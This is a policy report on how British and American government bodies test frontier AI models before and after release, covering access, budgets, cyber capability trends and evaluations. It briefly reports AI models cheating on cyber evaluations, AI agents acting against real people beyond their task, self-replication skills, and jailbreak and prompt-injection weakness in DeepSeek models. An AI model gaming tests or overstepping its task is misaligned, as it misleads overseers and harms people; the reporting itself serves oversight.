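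For this work, the institute needs more access than an ordinary chatbot account provides. It wants a version of the model that the developer has trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse harmful requests, because a model that refuses to explain how to break into a network may still know how. It also wants to be able to switch off the other safeguards and train the model further. The testers ask to talk to the developer's evaluation team before and during the test, and to see the team's internal results.

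To protect companies' confidential information, the institute uses code names for each company and each pre-release exercise, and only people on a named list can see the details. It also needs assurances that the developer won't log its questions, because a company that could read them could train its next model to pass the tests.

Before choosing tests, the institute's staff work out how an ability could lead to harm, for example how skill at coding could help someone attack a power grid. They concentrate on chemical and biological misuse, cyber attacks, models acting without supervision, and the strength of safeguards. They also study effects on society, such as persuasion. The institute has found that performance varies greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one is weak evidence of low ability in the others.

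The institute tests models in tiers, so a model that surprises the testers takes the longest to assess. This means the testers are most likely to run out of time on surprising models, which matter most.

The institute tries to report its results to the developer before release. The developer then decides what, if anything, to change. It might, for example, strengthen its safeguards against an attack the testers used. Results also go to British officials and allied governments, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, turns some of them into advice for businesses. For its first two years the institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. This is understandable because much of the material is sensitive, but it means outsiders can seldom check whether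 a developer acted on a finding. The government made a similar complaint about the companies in 2023.

The institute's early published pre-release tests include those of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which it ran jointly with its American counterpart in late 2024. In a more recent test, reported in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute later received a newer version, which did better and solved a second simulation that no earlier model had solved. This improvement shows a risk in testing an early version to gain time, as the institute has considered doing, because the released version may be more capable.

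### Money, staff and models

The institute took on 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, and its technical team had more than 30 people by May. The institute says it now has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. Bloomberg has described it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, but its annual budget is still smaller than the cost of developing a single leading model.

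UK AISI had tested 16 models by November 2024 and more than 30 by December 2025, so the number tested per year changed little as the team grew. One likely reason is that each model now needs more work, since a model that can carry out a long attack is harder to examine than one that answers questions.

### A new name in February 2025

On 14 February 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The founding paper had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the harms to study. Bias is not among the research areas the institute now gives as examples, and crime has become more prominent, with work on fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

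The institute kept much of its older safety agenda under the new name. It still studies whether people could lose control of AI systems and how AI influences people's views, and it has added research on how to keep control of AI systems.

The institute dropped the promise to minimise surprise from its mission statement before it was renamed. By October 2024 its stated purpose was to give governments an empirical understanding of the safety of AI systems, and the current version refers to a scientific understanding of risks. This aim is narrower because a well-informed government can keep what it knows to itself, so the rest of humanity may still be surprised.

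The institute has continued working to minimise surprise. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that Britain wanted to understand these systems "as they evolve, not after the fact". The institute measures how quickly AI's cyber capabilities are improving to help governments prepare, and since late 2025 it has published more of its findings.

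### How fast the institute found abilities growing

In December 2025, the AI Security Institute released its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public account of the trends in its test results. On several tests, models' success rates rose from near zero to about half in roughly two years.

| Test | Earlier success rate | Later success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | Just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% (late 2025) |
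| Software tasks that take a person an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers | 5% (2023) | 60% (2025) |

The institute had seen no evidence of models trying to copy themselves unprompted. Its staff had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system they tested, although the best safeguards were improving. For some kinds of malicious request, getting past one model's safeguards took experts 40 times as much effort as getting past those of a model released six months earlier.

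In biology, people with PhDs scored 38% on a set of difficult open-ended questions. The best models scored up to 60% higher in relative terms, or about 61%. In a separate study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the other group did, not 94% (4.7 times 20%). Someone would still have to carry out the instructions successfully to produce a working virus.

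The cyber trend is the most useful for judging whether the institute can give early warning. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, which it treated as the slowest plausible rate. By February 2026 its internal estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. At that rate, models would handle tasks 5.9 times as long after a year, rather than 2.8 times. In May, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had since done much better than either trend predicted.

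The February estimate was fairly solid. Leaving out any single model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's results for software tasks implied a similar 4.2 months. But only six tasks in the set would take an expert 8 hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a tight limit on computing. The institute could tell that the new models were ahead of the trend, but its tests were too easy to show how far ahead. In July 2026 the institute also reported finding models that cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to check how a model got a high score before treating it as a measure of skill.

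UK AISI noticed the acceleration within months but did not predict it. The public found out later, because the December report gave the 8-month figure and the institute did not publish the 4.7-month estimate until May, when new models had already overtaken it.

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. A government that sees a new hacking ability in a closed model on its release day may therefore have about half a year's warning before anyone can download a model with similar ability, and less if the gap keeps shrinking.

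### Zero Energy

After Claude Mythos Preview finished the simulated company attack, the institute worked with the NCSC to build harder cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for models to attack. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than the earlier, weakly defended network. Its design went through a security review and nobody deliberately left a way in, so a model has to find a weakness that the designers don't know about.

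The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of GPT-6.2 Astra runs at 12. If the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 suggest, with 95% confidence, that the model's true success rate on this range is at least 78%.

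*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the testers had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". They had started building harder ranges only after April, so the hardest of them lasted less than eight months.

In 2024 the institute had recommended giving partial credit on difficult tasks to make this kind of shock less likely. Partial credit is easy to give on a range with a planned route. The earlier company attack has 32 steps, and testers can count how many a model completes. Zero Energy has no planned route, so its designers could not list all the steps in advance. This makes it a more realistic test, but probably a less useful one for early warning.

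The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results measure the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. OpenAI had already released both models when the results came out. The NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, the kind of response open to a government that can test a model but has no say over its release.

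In August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people, well outside their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests, and OpenAI and Anthropic both released major models during the pause. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume, after staff had tightened internet controls, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how they design evaluations. Rapid testing requires secure facilities as well as good tests, because one accident can halt testing just when new models arrive.

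### The White House request of September 2026

Those September releases also showed how weak the institute's claim to access was. At the start of the month Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to a set of American organisations. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not given the model to the institute before release, the first time the company had bypassed it. That same week the institute tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI classed as having "critical" cyber capability.

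On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the US wanted to secure its systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

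Security is a good reason for American agencies to want early access, and the United States had its own voluntary review of new models by then. It is a weaker reason to make Britain wait, since both countries can test a model at the same time, as they did with o1. The request would make more sense if officials feared that details of flaws in American systems might leak through an ally, but they did not say so publicly. The official's account of the policy is also hard to reconcile with the testing of GPT-6 Astra, unless the American testers finished before the British began.

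Testing after the American agencies, rather than alongside them, could delay Britain's results by weeks. Suppose a developer gives 30 days' notice of a release and the American agencies use all of it. If UK AISI then needs 30 days to run tests it has already built, it would get its results 30 days after release instead of on release day.

The two developers behaved differently, although the record for OpenAI has a gap.

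| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Early September | Did not give UK AISI Mythos 5.1 | Let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra |
| 22 September | Reportedly did not submit Opus 5.5 | Unclear whether it shared GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
| By 1 December | Unclear whether it has supplied its newest models | Let UK AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra with cyber safeguards off |

There is little evidence on Claude Opus 5.5. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted it as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit, but neither company had answered questions before the article was published. The evidence on Mythos 5.1 is clearer. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible, and Henry de Zoete, director of UK AISI, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model.

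The White House then reversed its ban. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give UK AISI early access. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the change to lobbying by Narayan. At first, the only source for the news was one newspaper's report. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment when Reuters asked (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026).

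The December results support what the report said about OpenAI. GPT-6.2 Astra came out after the reversal, and the institute would have needed OpenAI's help to test it without its safeguards. All three models tested in December were OpenAI's. The institute said it expected to test other companies' models later, which might mean that Anthropic had not yet provided one, or only that the institute had not yet tested Anthropic's models on Zero Energy.

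How much Britain loses when a developer withholds a model depends on who else can use it. Claude Opus 5.5 went on public sale, so the institute could still test it, though late and with the safeguards on. It couldn't do the same with Mythos 5.1, which only American organisations could use. The institute therefore depended most on Washington for a specialised cyber model, the kind it would most want to test.

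A law could strengthen the institute's position somewhat. In November 2024 the government was planning to give the institute a statutory basis, but nearly two years later developers were still providing models voluntarily. The measures that Narayan was preparing in October 2026 would make operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches, so the government would learn about attacks after they had happened. Parliament could also require tests before a developer sells a model in Britain. That requirement would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had not offered the model in Britain.

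## American programmes for rapid testing, 2023 to May 2026

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required the developers of the largest AI models to report to the government. Britain still has no power to require such reports. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence.

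### A duty to report

The order required companies to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model that used more than a set amount of computation. They also had to describe how they protected the model's weights and hand over the results of their red-teaming. The provisional threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training computation, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

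Because the duty covered planned training, officials could hear about a model months before its release, which is the early notice they need according to Hobbhahn's argument. But they would learn only what the company had found. The order did not require anyone to give the government a model to test, and it gave officials no power to stop a release. Computation was also a crude basis for deciding which models companies had to report, as the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 later showed.

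The duty lasted less than 15 months. According to an analysis from Fudan University, President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Klare (2026) reports in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that Trump also told senior officials that month to end all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced models. From then on, federal officials depended on what developers chose to share.

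### Six deadlines for testing

Biden had meanwhile ordered the government to build its own tests. He did so in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, which he signed on 24 October 2024. Section 3.3 amounts to a plan for rapid test capacity, with a named agency and a date for each part.

The plan separated classified testing from unclassified testing. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had created in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would lead unclassified tests before release and deal with developers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, would build classified tests of hacking ability. The Energy Department, which maintains the country's nuclear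 weapons, would test for nuclear and radiological dangers.

| Task | Agency | Days allowed | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop "rapid systematic classified testing" of offensive cyber ability | NSA | 120 | 21 February 2025 |
| Seek to develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risks | Energy Department | 120 | 21 February 2025 |
| Pursue tests of at least two frontier models before release | AI Safety Institute | 180 | 22 April 2025 |
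| Complete a first nuclear evaluation of a frontier model | Energy Department | 180 | 22 April 2025 |
| Plan classified chemical and biological tests | Energy, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute | 210 | 22 May 2025 |
| Start a pilot project able to run those tests | Energy Department | 270 | 21 July 2025 |

Developers could decline to take part in any of these programmes, including the tests before release. The AI Safety Institute's target of testing two models was "subject to private sector cooperation".

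The nuclear instructions are the most detailed. The Energy Department had to finish each initial evaluation within 30 days of the model becoming available "at an appropriate classification level". It had to test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after further training that might bring out more ability. The deadline did not include the time needed to move the model into a secure government facility. Biden's staff evidently anticipated this delay, because they also told the department to develop the technical and legal tools for moving models quickly.

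Biological testing was further behind. The agencies had seven months just to produce a plan for classified chemical and biological tests. Among other things, they had to consider how to keep the tests from being mistaken for weapons development, because a country that studies how well AI can help design a pathogen may appear to others to want one.

Biden left office 88 days after signing the memorandum, and the earliest of these deadlines fell on day 120. Trump's officials would therefore have to do the work, and he had told them to dismantle Biden's rules for advanced models.

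### What the agencies delivered

The AI Safety Institute tested two models jointly with UK AISI, arguably meeting its two-model target ahead of schedule. One of them, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, may not count because Anthropic had released it two days before Biden signed the memorandum. This matters little now, since the American institute has tested many more models.

It also brought other agencies into the work within a month. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce on 20 November 2024. The institute chaired it. The first members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to jointly develop tests, assess risks and run red-teaming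 exercises. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

TRAINS addresses the need for secret knowledge in some tests, a problem that also shaped the British institute. Because TRAINS is a standing group, people skilled at testing language models can find weapons experts before a model arrives.

It is much harder to tell whether the NSA and the Energy Department met their deadlines, because the tests are classified and membership of a taskforce does not prove that a test works. Some of the work may not have been finished. In June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gives the NSA's director, acting for the Secretary of War, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. An administration that already had agreed methods would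 have less reason to order them. The memorandum also asks for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

The hint is weak, though. The 2026 instructions are mainly about whether systems that soldiers and spies use will work reliably. NSM-25 had treated that separately from whether a commercial model could help an attacker, and the NSA may have had its hacking tests ready all along.

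The 2024 orders are no longer in force, because Trump's memorandum "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its associated guidance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) dates the signing to 5 June and describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. NSM-25 had therefore formally stayed in force for 19 months, through all its testing deadlines, even though Trump had revoked the executive order it came from. Three days before replacing it, he had signed a new executive order that brought back classified cyber tests in a different form.

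### A new name and five agreements

The Commerce Department kept its institute after the change of president. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which remained the main contact for developers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes the new mandate as more focused on national security risks and foreign developments.

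The following month the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which gave CAISI many tasks, including recruiting experts, building evaluations, tracking AI progress at home and abroad, and sharing the findings. IFP notes that the plan sets out what agencies "should" do and does not bind them. CAISI now had wider duties than its predecessor, but the plan gave it no legal right to funding or to access to AI models.

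CAISI got access to models through agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match its new instructions. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading unreleased models.

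Developers frequently supply CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards, which looks similar to the access UK AISI asks for. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. This partly matches the arrangement Biden had ordered, in which unclassified and classified testers would work on the same model.

NIST's announcement mentions no minimum notice period, however, so seven days' notice would satisfy an agreement of this kind as well as 30. Developers remain free to withdraw. The number of evaluations is also a poor measure of their depth, since an afternoon of automated questions and a month of expert red-teaming could each count as one.

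CAISI's leadership was unstable just when the new agreements needed managing. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The next director resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was running CAISI as acting director, some of the staff had left, and the administration had renamed CAISI again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Access depends on trust between testers and companies, and so much turnover probably damages that trust.

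### Testing DeepSeek after release

None of the five agreements covers a Chinese developer. When DeepSeek, a company based in Hangzhou, publishes an open-weight model, American officials get it at the same time as everyone else, so they can't start testing it before release. Once they have it, they can remove its safeguards or train it further without asking anybody, which is an advantage over testing an American model.

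CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025. The CADE Project's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* lists three, R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, which CAISI compared with four American models. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the American models did better on nearly all of the 19 benchmarks, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity.

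CAISI also found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than the American models and much easier to jailbreak, or prompt into ignoring their safeguards. They were also easier to hijack with planted instructions that divert an AI agent from its user's task. They repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. These findings would all matter to a business choosing a model, but an official worried about a sudden new danger would mainly need the cyber results.

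The dates show how late a test can be when it begins with publication.

| DeepSeek model | Released | Days until CAISI's report |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | 253 |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 125 |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 40 |

The figure for R1 mostly reflects the fact that CAISI had no instruction to test it. CAISI tested the model under the AI Action Plan, which did not exist until July. The 40 days for V3.1 are a fairer measure of CAISI's speed. They are close to the earlier illustration, in which a prepared government with no advance notice would get its answer 30 days after release. Officials may also have seen results before the public did.

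The delay mattered because people were adopting the models in the meantime. Digital Watch reports that downloads had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. CAISI could only warn of risks to application developers, consumers and national security, as it did in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

CAISI later ran DeepSeek V4 Pro through nine benchmarks in five fields and judged it the most capable Chinese model so far. CAISI had built one of the nine, PortBench, itself and kept it private, which gave it a software engineering test whose questions no developer could have used to train a model.

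| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench (software, private) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software, public) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro trails OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 7 percentage points on the public software test and by 34 on PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, shows nearly the same pattern, with gaps of 8 and 37 points. It is therefore more likely that the public test had become too easy to separate good models from very good ones than that DeepSeek had trained its model on the public questions. An official who saw only the public software, science and mathematics scores would have thought that DeepSeek had almost caught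 up. On the cyber test and PortBench, which are more relevant to hacking, DeepSeek's model scored about level with a small American one.

CAISI's results are consistent with UK AISI's later estimate of how far DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed closed models on cyber tasks. They are much less useful for assessing weapons risks, because CAISI tested cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and a model's score on science exam questions is only very indirect evidence of whether it could guide someone through making a pathogen.

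Testers have to improve their tests, but each improvement interrupts the series of comparable scores needed to measure how fast models are changing. CAISI (2025) released another evaluation on 12 December 2025, using a larger set of questions about Communist Party talking points, and cautioned that readers could not compare the scores directly with September's. Testers usually address this problem by running the old and new versions side by side for a while, which costs money.

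### The request for 2027

In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, for the year starting in October 2026, NIST asked for $16.053 million more for CAISI, on top of a base of $11 million. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign systems, and $5 million for research and published evaluations. The CAISI increase was the only programme increase in a request that would cut NIST's total budget by 54%, mostly by dropping projects that members of Congress had added.

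Published figures for CAISI's existing budget vary, and so do those for the increase.

- Congress allowed CAISI "up to" $10 million for 2026, within at least $55 million for NIST's AI work as a whole, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. The $10 million is a ceiling.
- NIST uses $11 million as the base for its request.
- IFP counts $15 million, because CAISI also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years.
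- Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, describe an increase of $17 million, to $28 million. They appear to have included $0.947 million that the budget submission sets aside for rising costs across all of NIST's AI work.

The increase would create 34 posts, including five for evaluation scientists, five for AI research scientists and two for senior specialists in offensive cyber work. None of the job titles mentions biology, although NIST gives chemical and biological threats as one reason for the money. Two posts are for physical scientists, who could be chemists, and CAISI can borrow expertise through TRAINS. Even so, the staffing plan looks better suited to a sudden jump in AI hacking capabilities than to one in biological capabilities.

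NIST assumes that hiring will take time, so the 34 new posts would provide the equivalent of 25 full-time people in the first year. Their salaries come to $3.7 million, less than a quarter of the increase. The rest would go on benefits, research contracts, equipment and other costs.

In return, NIST promises more publications.

| Published rapid testing and evaluation reports | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
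|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the increase | 8 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Without it | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The $16 million works out to about $4 million for each of the four additional reports in 2027, though that figure is misleading because CAISI does most of its testing without publishing the results. The number of published reports is the only performance measure attached to the request, and it ignores speed. A report published 253 days after a model's release counts as much as one published the day before release. Biden's 30-day limit for nuclear evaluations was a better measure of readiness because it set a deadline for an answer. Counting publications became even less suitable later in 2026, when CAISI stopped publishing its reports.

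### What full capacity might cost

After the releases of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, IFP published two estimates of the funding CAISI would need for its work under the Action Plan. With $26 million a year, a "limited" CAISI could run basic tests for the main dangers on new American and foreign models and write some standards. An "equipped" CAISI, with $84 million, could carry out all its tasks.

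The estimates come from the bottom up. IFP's researchers sorted the tasks into four groups, estimated the staff each would take, and checked their figures with people at evaluation organisations and against the size of bodies such as UK AISI. They assumed a salary of $195,200 a person, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and other internal costs. That makes about $350,000 each. For the equipped version, the groups cost:

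- $3.5 million to bring AI experts into government
- $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards
- $13.7 million to monitor AI and run the evaluations
- $10.2 million to share findings and work with industry and other countries

These add up to $52 million, which would pay for roughly 150 people if nearly all of it went on staff. IFP then adds one support worker for every six to ten technical staff and 10% for overhead. On that base it adds 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. With one support worker for every six technical staff, the sum is:

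52 × 7/6 × 1.10 × 1.18 = $79 million

With one for every ten, the total is $74 million. The published assumptions therefore give a total $5 million to $10 million below IFP's headline figure of "up to" $84 million. The difference is too small to change the argument.

Two of the assumptions look optimistic. IFP expects finished tests to "run for many years before needing major updates", so that CAISI could move the people who wrote them to other work. But Zero Energy and ARC-AGI-3 each lasted about eight months at most. If new tests last no longer, the $24.6 million for developing them is a permanent cost and may be too low. The computing allowance of $5 million to $6 million a year also seems small, given how much UK AISI's cyber results improved with a larger budget for each task.

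Higher salaries could also raise the total. The best-paid technical posts in NIST's request would pay $169,279, and IFP's figure for a typical salary is 15% higher. IFP thinks senior researchers would need even more, because CAISI has to compete with AI companies for them.

However, a government that only wanted warning of dangerous models could leave out a good deal of the equipped version, such as hackathons and international standards, which have other purposes. Developing and running evaluations, including the standards work that IFP groups with them, accounts for $38.3 million of the $52 million.

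IFP's figure of $84 million is close to UK AISI's whole annual budget, and CAISI's $10 million is about an eighth of that budget. IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave its testers the same share of the government's budget as Britain does. This is a poorer guide than the absolute amounts, because a model costs about the same to test whichever country does it.

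NIST's request for $27 million almost matches the limited version. IFP points out that the administration prepared the request before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out. The request was for a larger CAISI to handle the models of early 2026, but newer models had come out before Congress could vote on it.

### What Congress has done since

In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write CAISI into law. CAISI existed by decision of the commerce secretary, so another secretary could close it. The sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, proposed $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called this figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew the right amount.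 He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit on how many technical experts CAISI could hire.

| Annual funding for CAISI | Amount |
|---|---|
| Congress's limit for 2026 | $10 million |
| House Science Committee bill | $20 million |
| IFP's limited version | $26 million |
| Administration's request for 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's equipped version | $84 million |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million |

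The committee's figure is lower than the administration's request. It is also only an authorisation, so a separate appropriations bill must provide the money.

Those bills have moved slowly. Gates and Szakal reported in June that the House version gave NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration wanted and 14% below the 2026 level. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five funding bills on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year they were meant to cover. The summary in its *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $1.1 billion for NIST and mentions AI as one use for the money, but includes no figure for CAISI. The omission means little, because Congress put the 2026 figure in an explanatory statement that accompanied the bill. In early November ABC News still gave CAISI's allocation as $10 million a year.

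The appropriations process had been no quicker the year before. Trump signed the 2026 act on 23 January, nearly four months after the fiscal year began, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). Agencies also start their budget requests long before the money is due. In June 2026 NIST was already preparing its request for the fiscal year starting 16 months later, in October 2027. That was the first ordinary request that could take account of the spring's new models.

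IFP lists some faster routes. NIST's leaders could move money from other laboratory work, since about 70% of the relevant account is flexible. The Commerce Department has a fund for one-off expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. Other agencies could pay CAISI for evaluations or lend it staff, though IFP doubts that this would support even the limited version. Moving money within NIST would be the quickest way to get a large sum, but the money would come from laboratories whose budgets the House bill already cuts.

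## Claude Mythos Preview and the government response in spring 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, when CAISI had a budget of about $10 million a year and the federal government was in litigation with Anthropic. The company considered the model so good at breaking into computers that it did not plan to release it to the public. Instead, it gave selected organisations access to let them find and repair flaws in their own software before other developers built similarly capable models.

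Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced this programme, named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

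To break in through a software flaw, an attacker must find the flaw and write an exploit, which is code or input that uses the flaw to do something forbidden, such as taking control of the machine. Epoch AI's analysis of the model treats these as separate skills.

Anthropic's security researchers published results for both skills on the day of the announcement. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers. The oldest it mentions was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

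Automated bug-hunting often produces false alarms, so Anthropic hired professionals to check the reports. They reviewed 198 and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. But Anthropic sends the flaws rated most severe for review first, so the remaining thousands of reports may be less reliable.

The bigger change was in turning flaws into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, had found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. The researchers had left out some of Firefox's defences, including the "sandbox" that confines a compromised page, so these exploits would not necessarily have taken over an ordinary user's computer.

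In a second experiment, the researchers ran their models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. They graded the worst failure each model could cause, from a simple crash at level 1 to complete control of the program's execution at level 5. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2, a little over twice as many as Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets.

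The model also reduced the skill an attacker would need. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and woke up to a complete, working exploit.

Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities, which they attribute to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Outsiders can't check this, and "explicitly" doesn't rule out training on coding exercises that reward much the same skills. But if the account is right, Anthropic would have truthfully told any official who asked beforehand that it was not developing a cyberweapon.

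The size of the gain may have surprised the company too. Only a month earlier, its researchers had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that they worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into exploits and then combine these into complete attacks.

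### Britain's tests and the arrival of GPT-5.5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version of the model before deployment. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview had ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens. It completed the whole attack in three of them and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack.

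Scoring each step separately gave some warning here, because Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway without ever finishing.

The test was easier than a real attack because the simulated network had no active defenders or defensive software, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it started with access to the network. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The early version also failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of that network, so the test revealed little about its skill with industrial systems.

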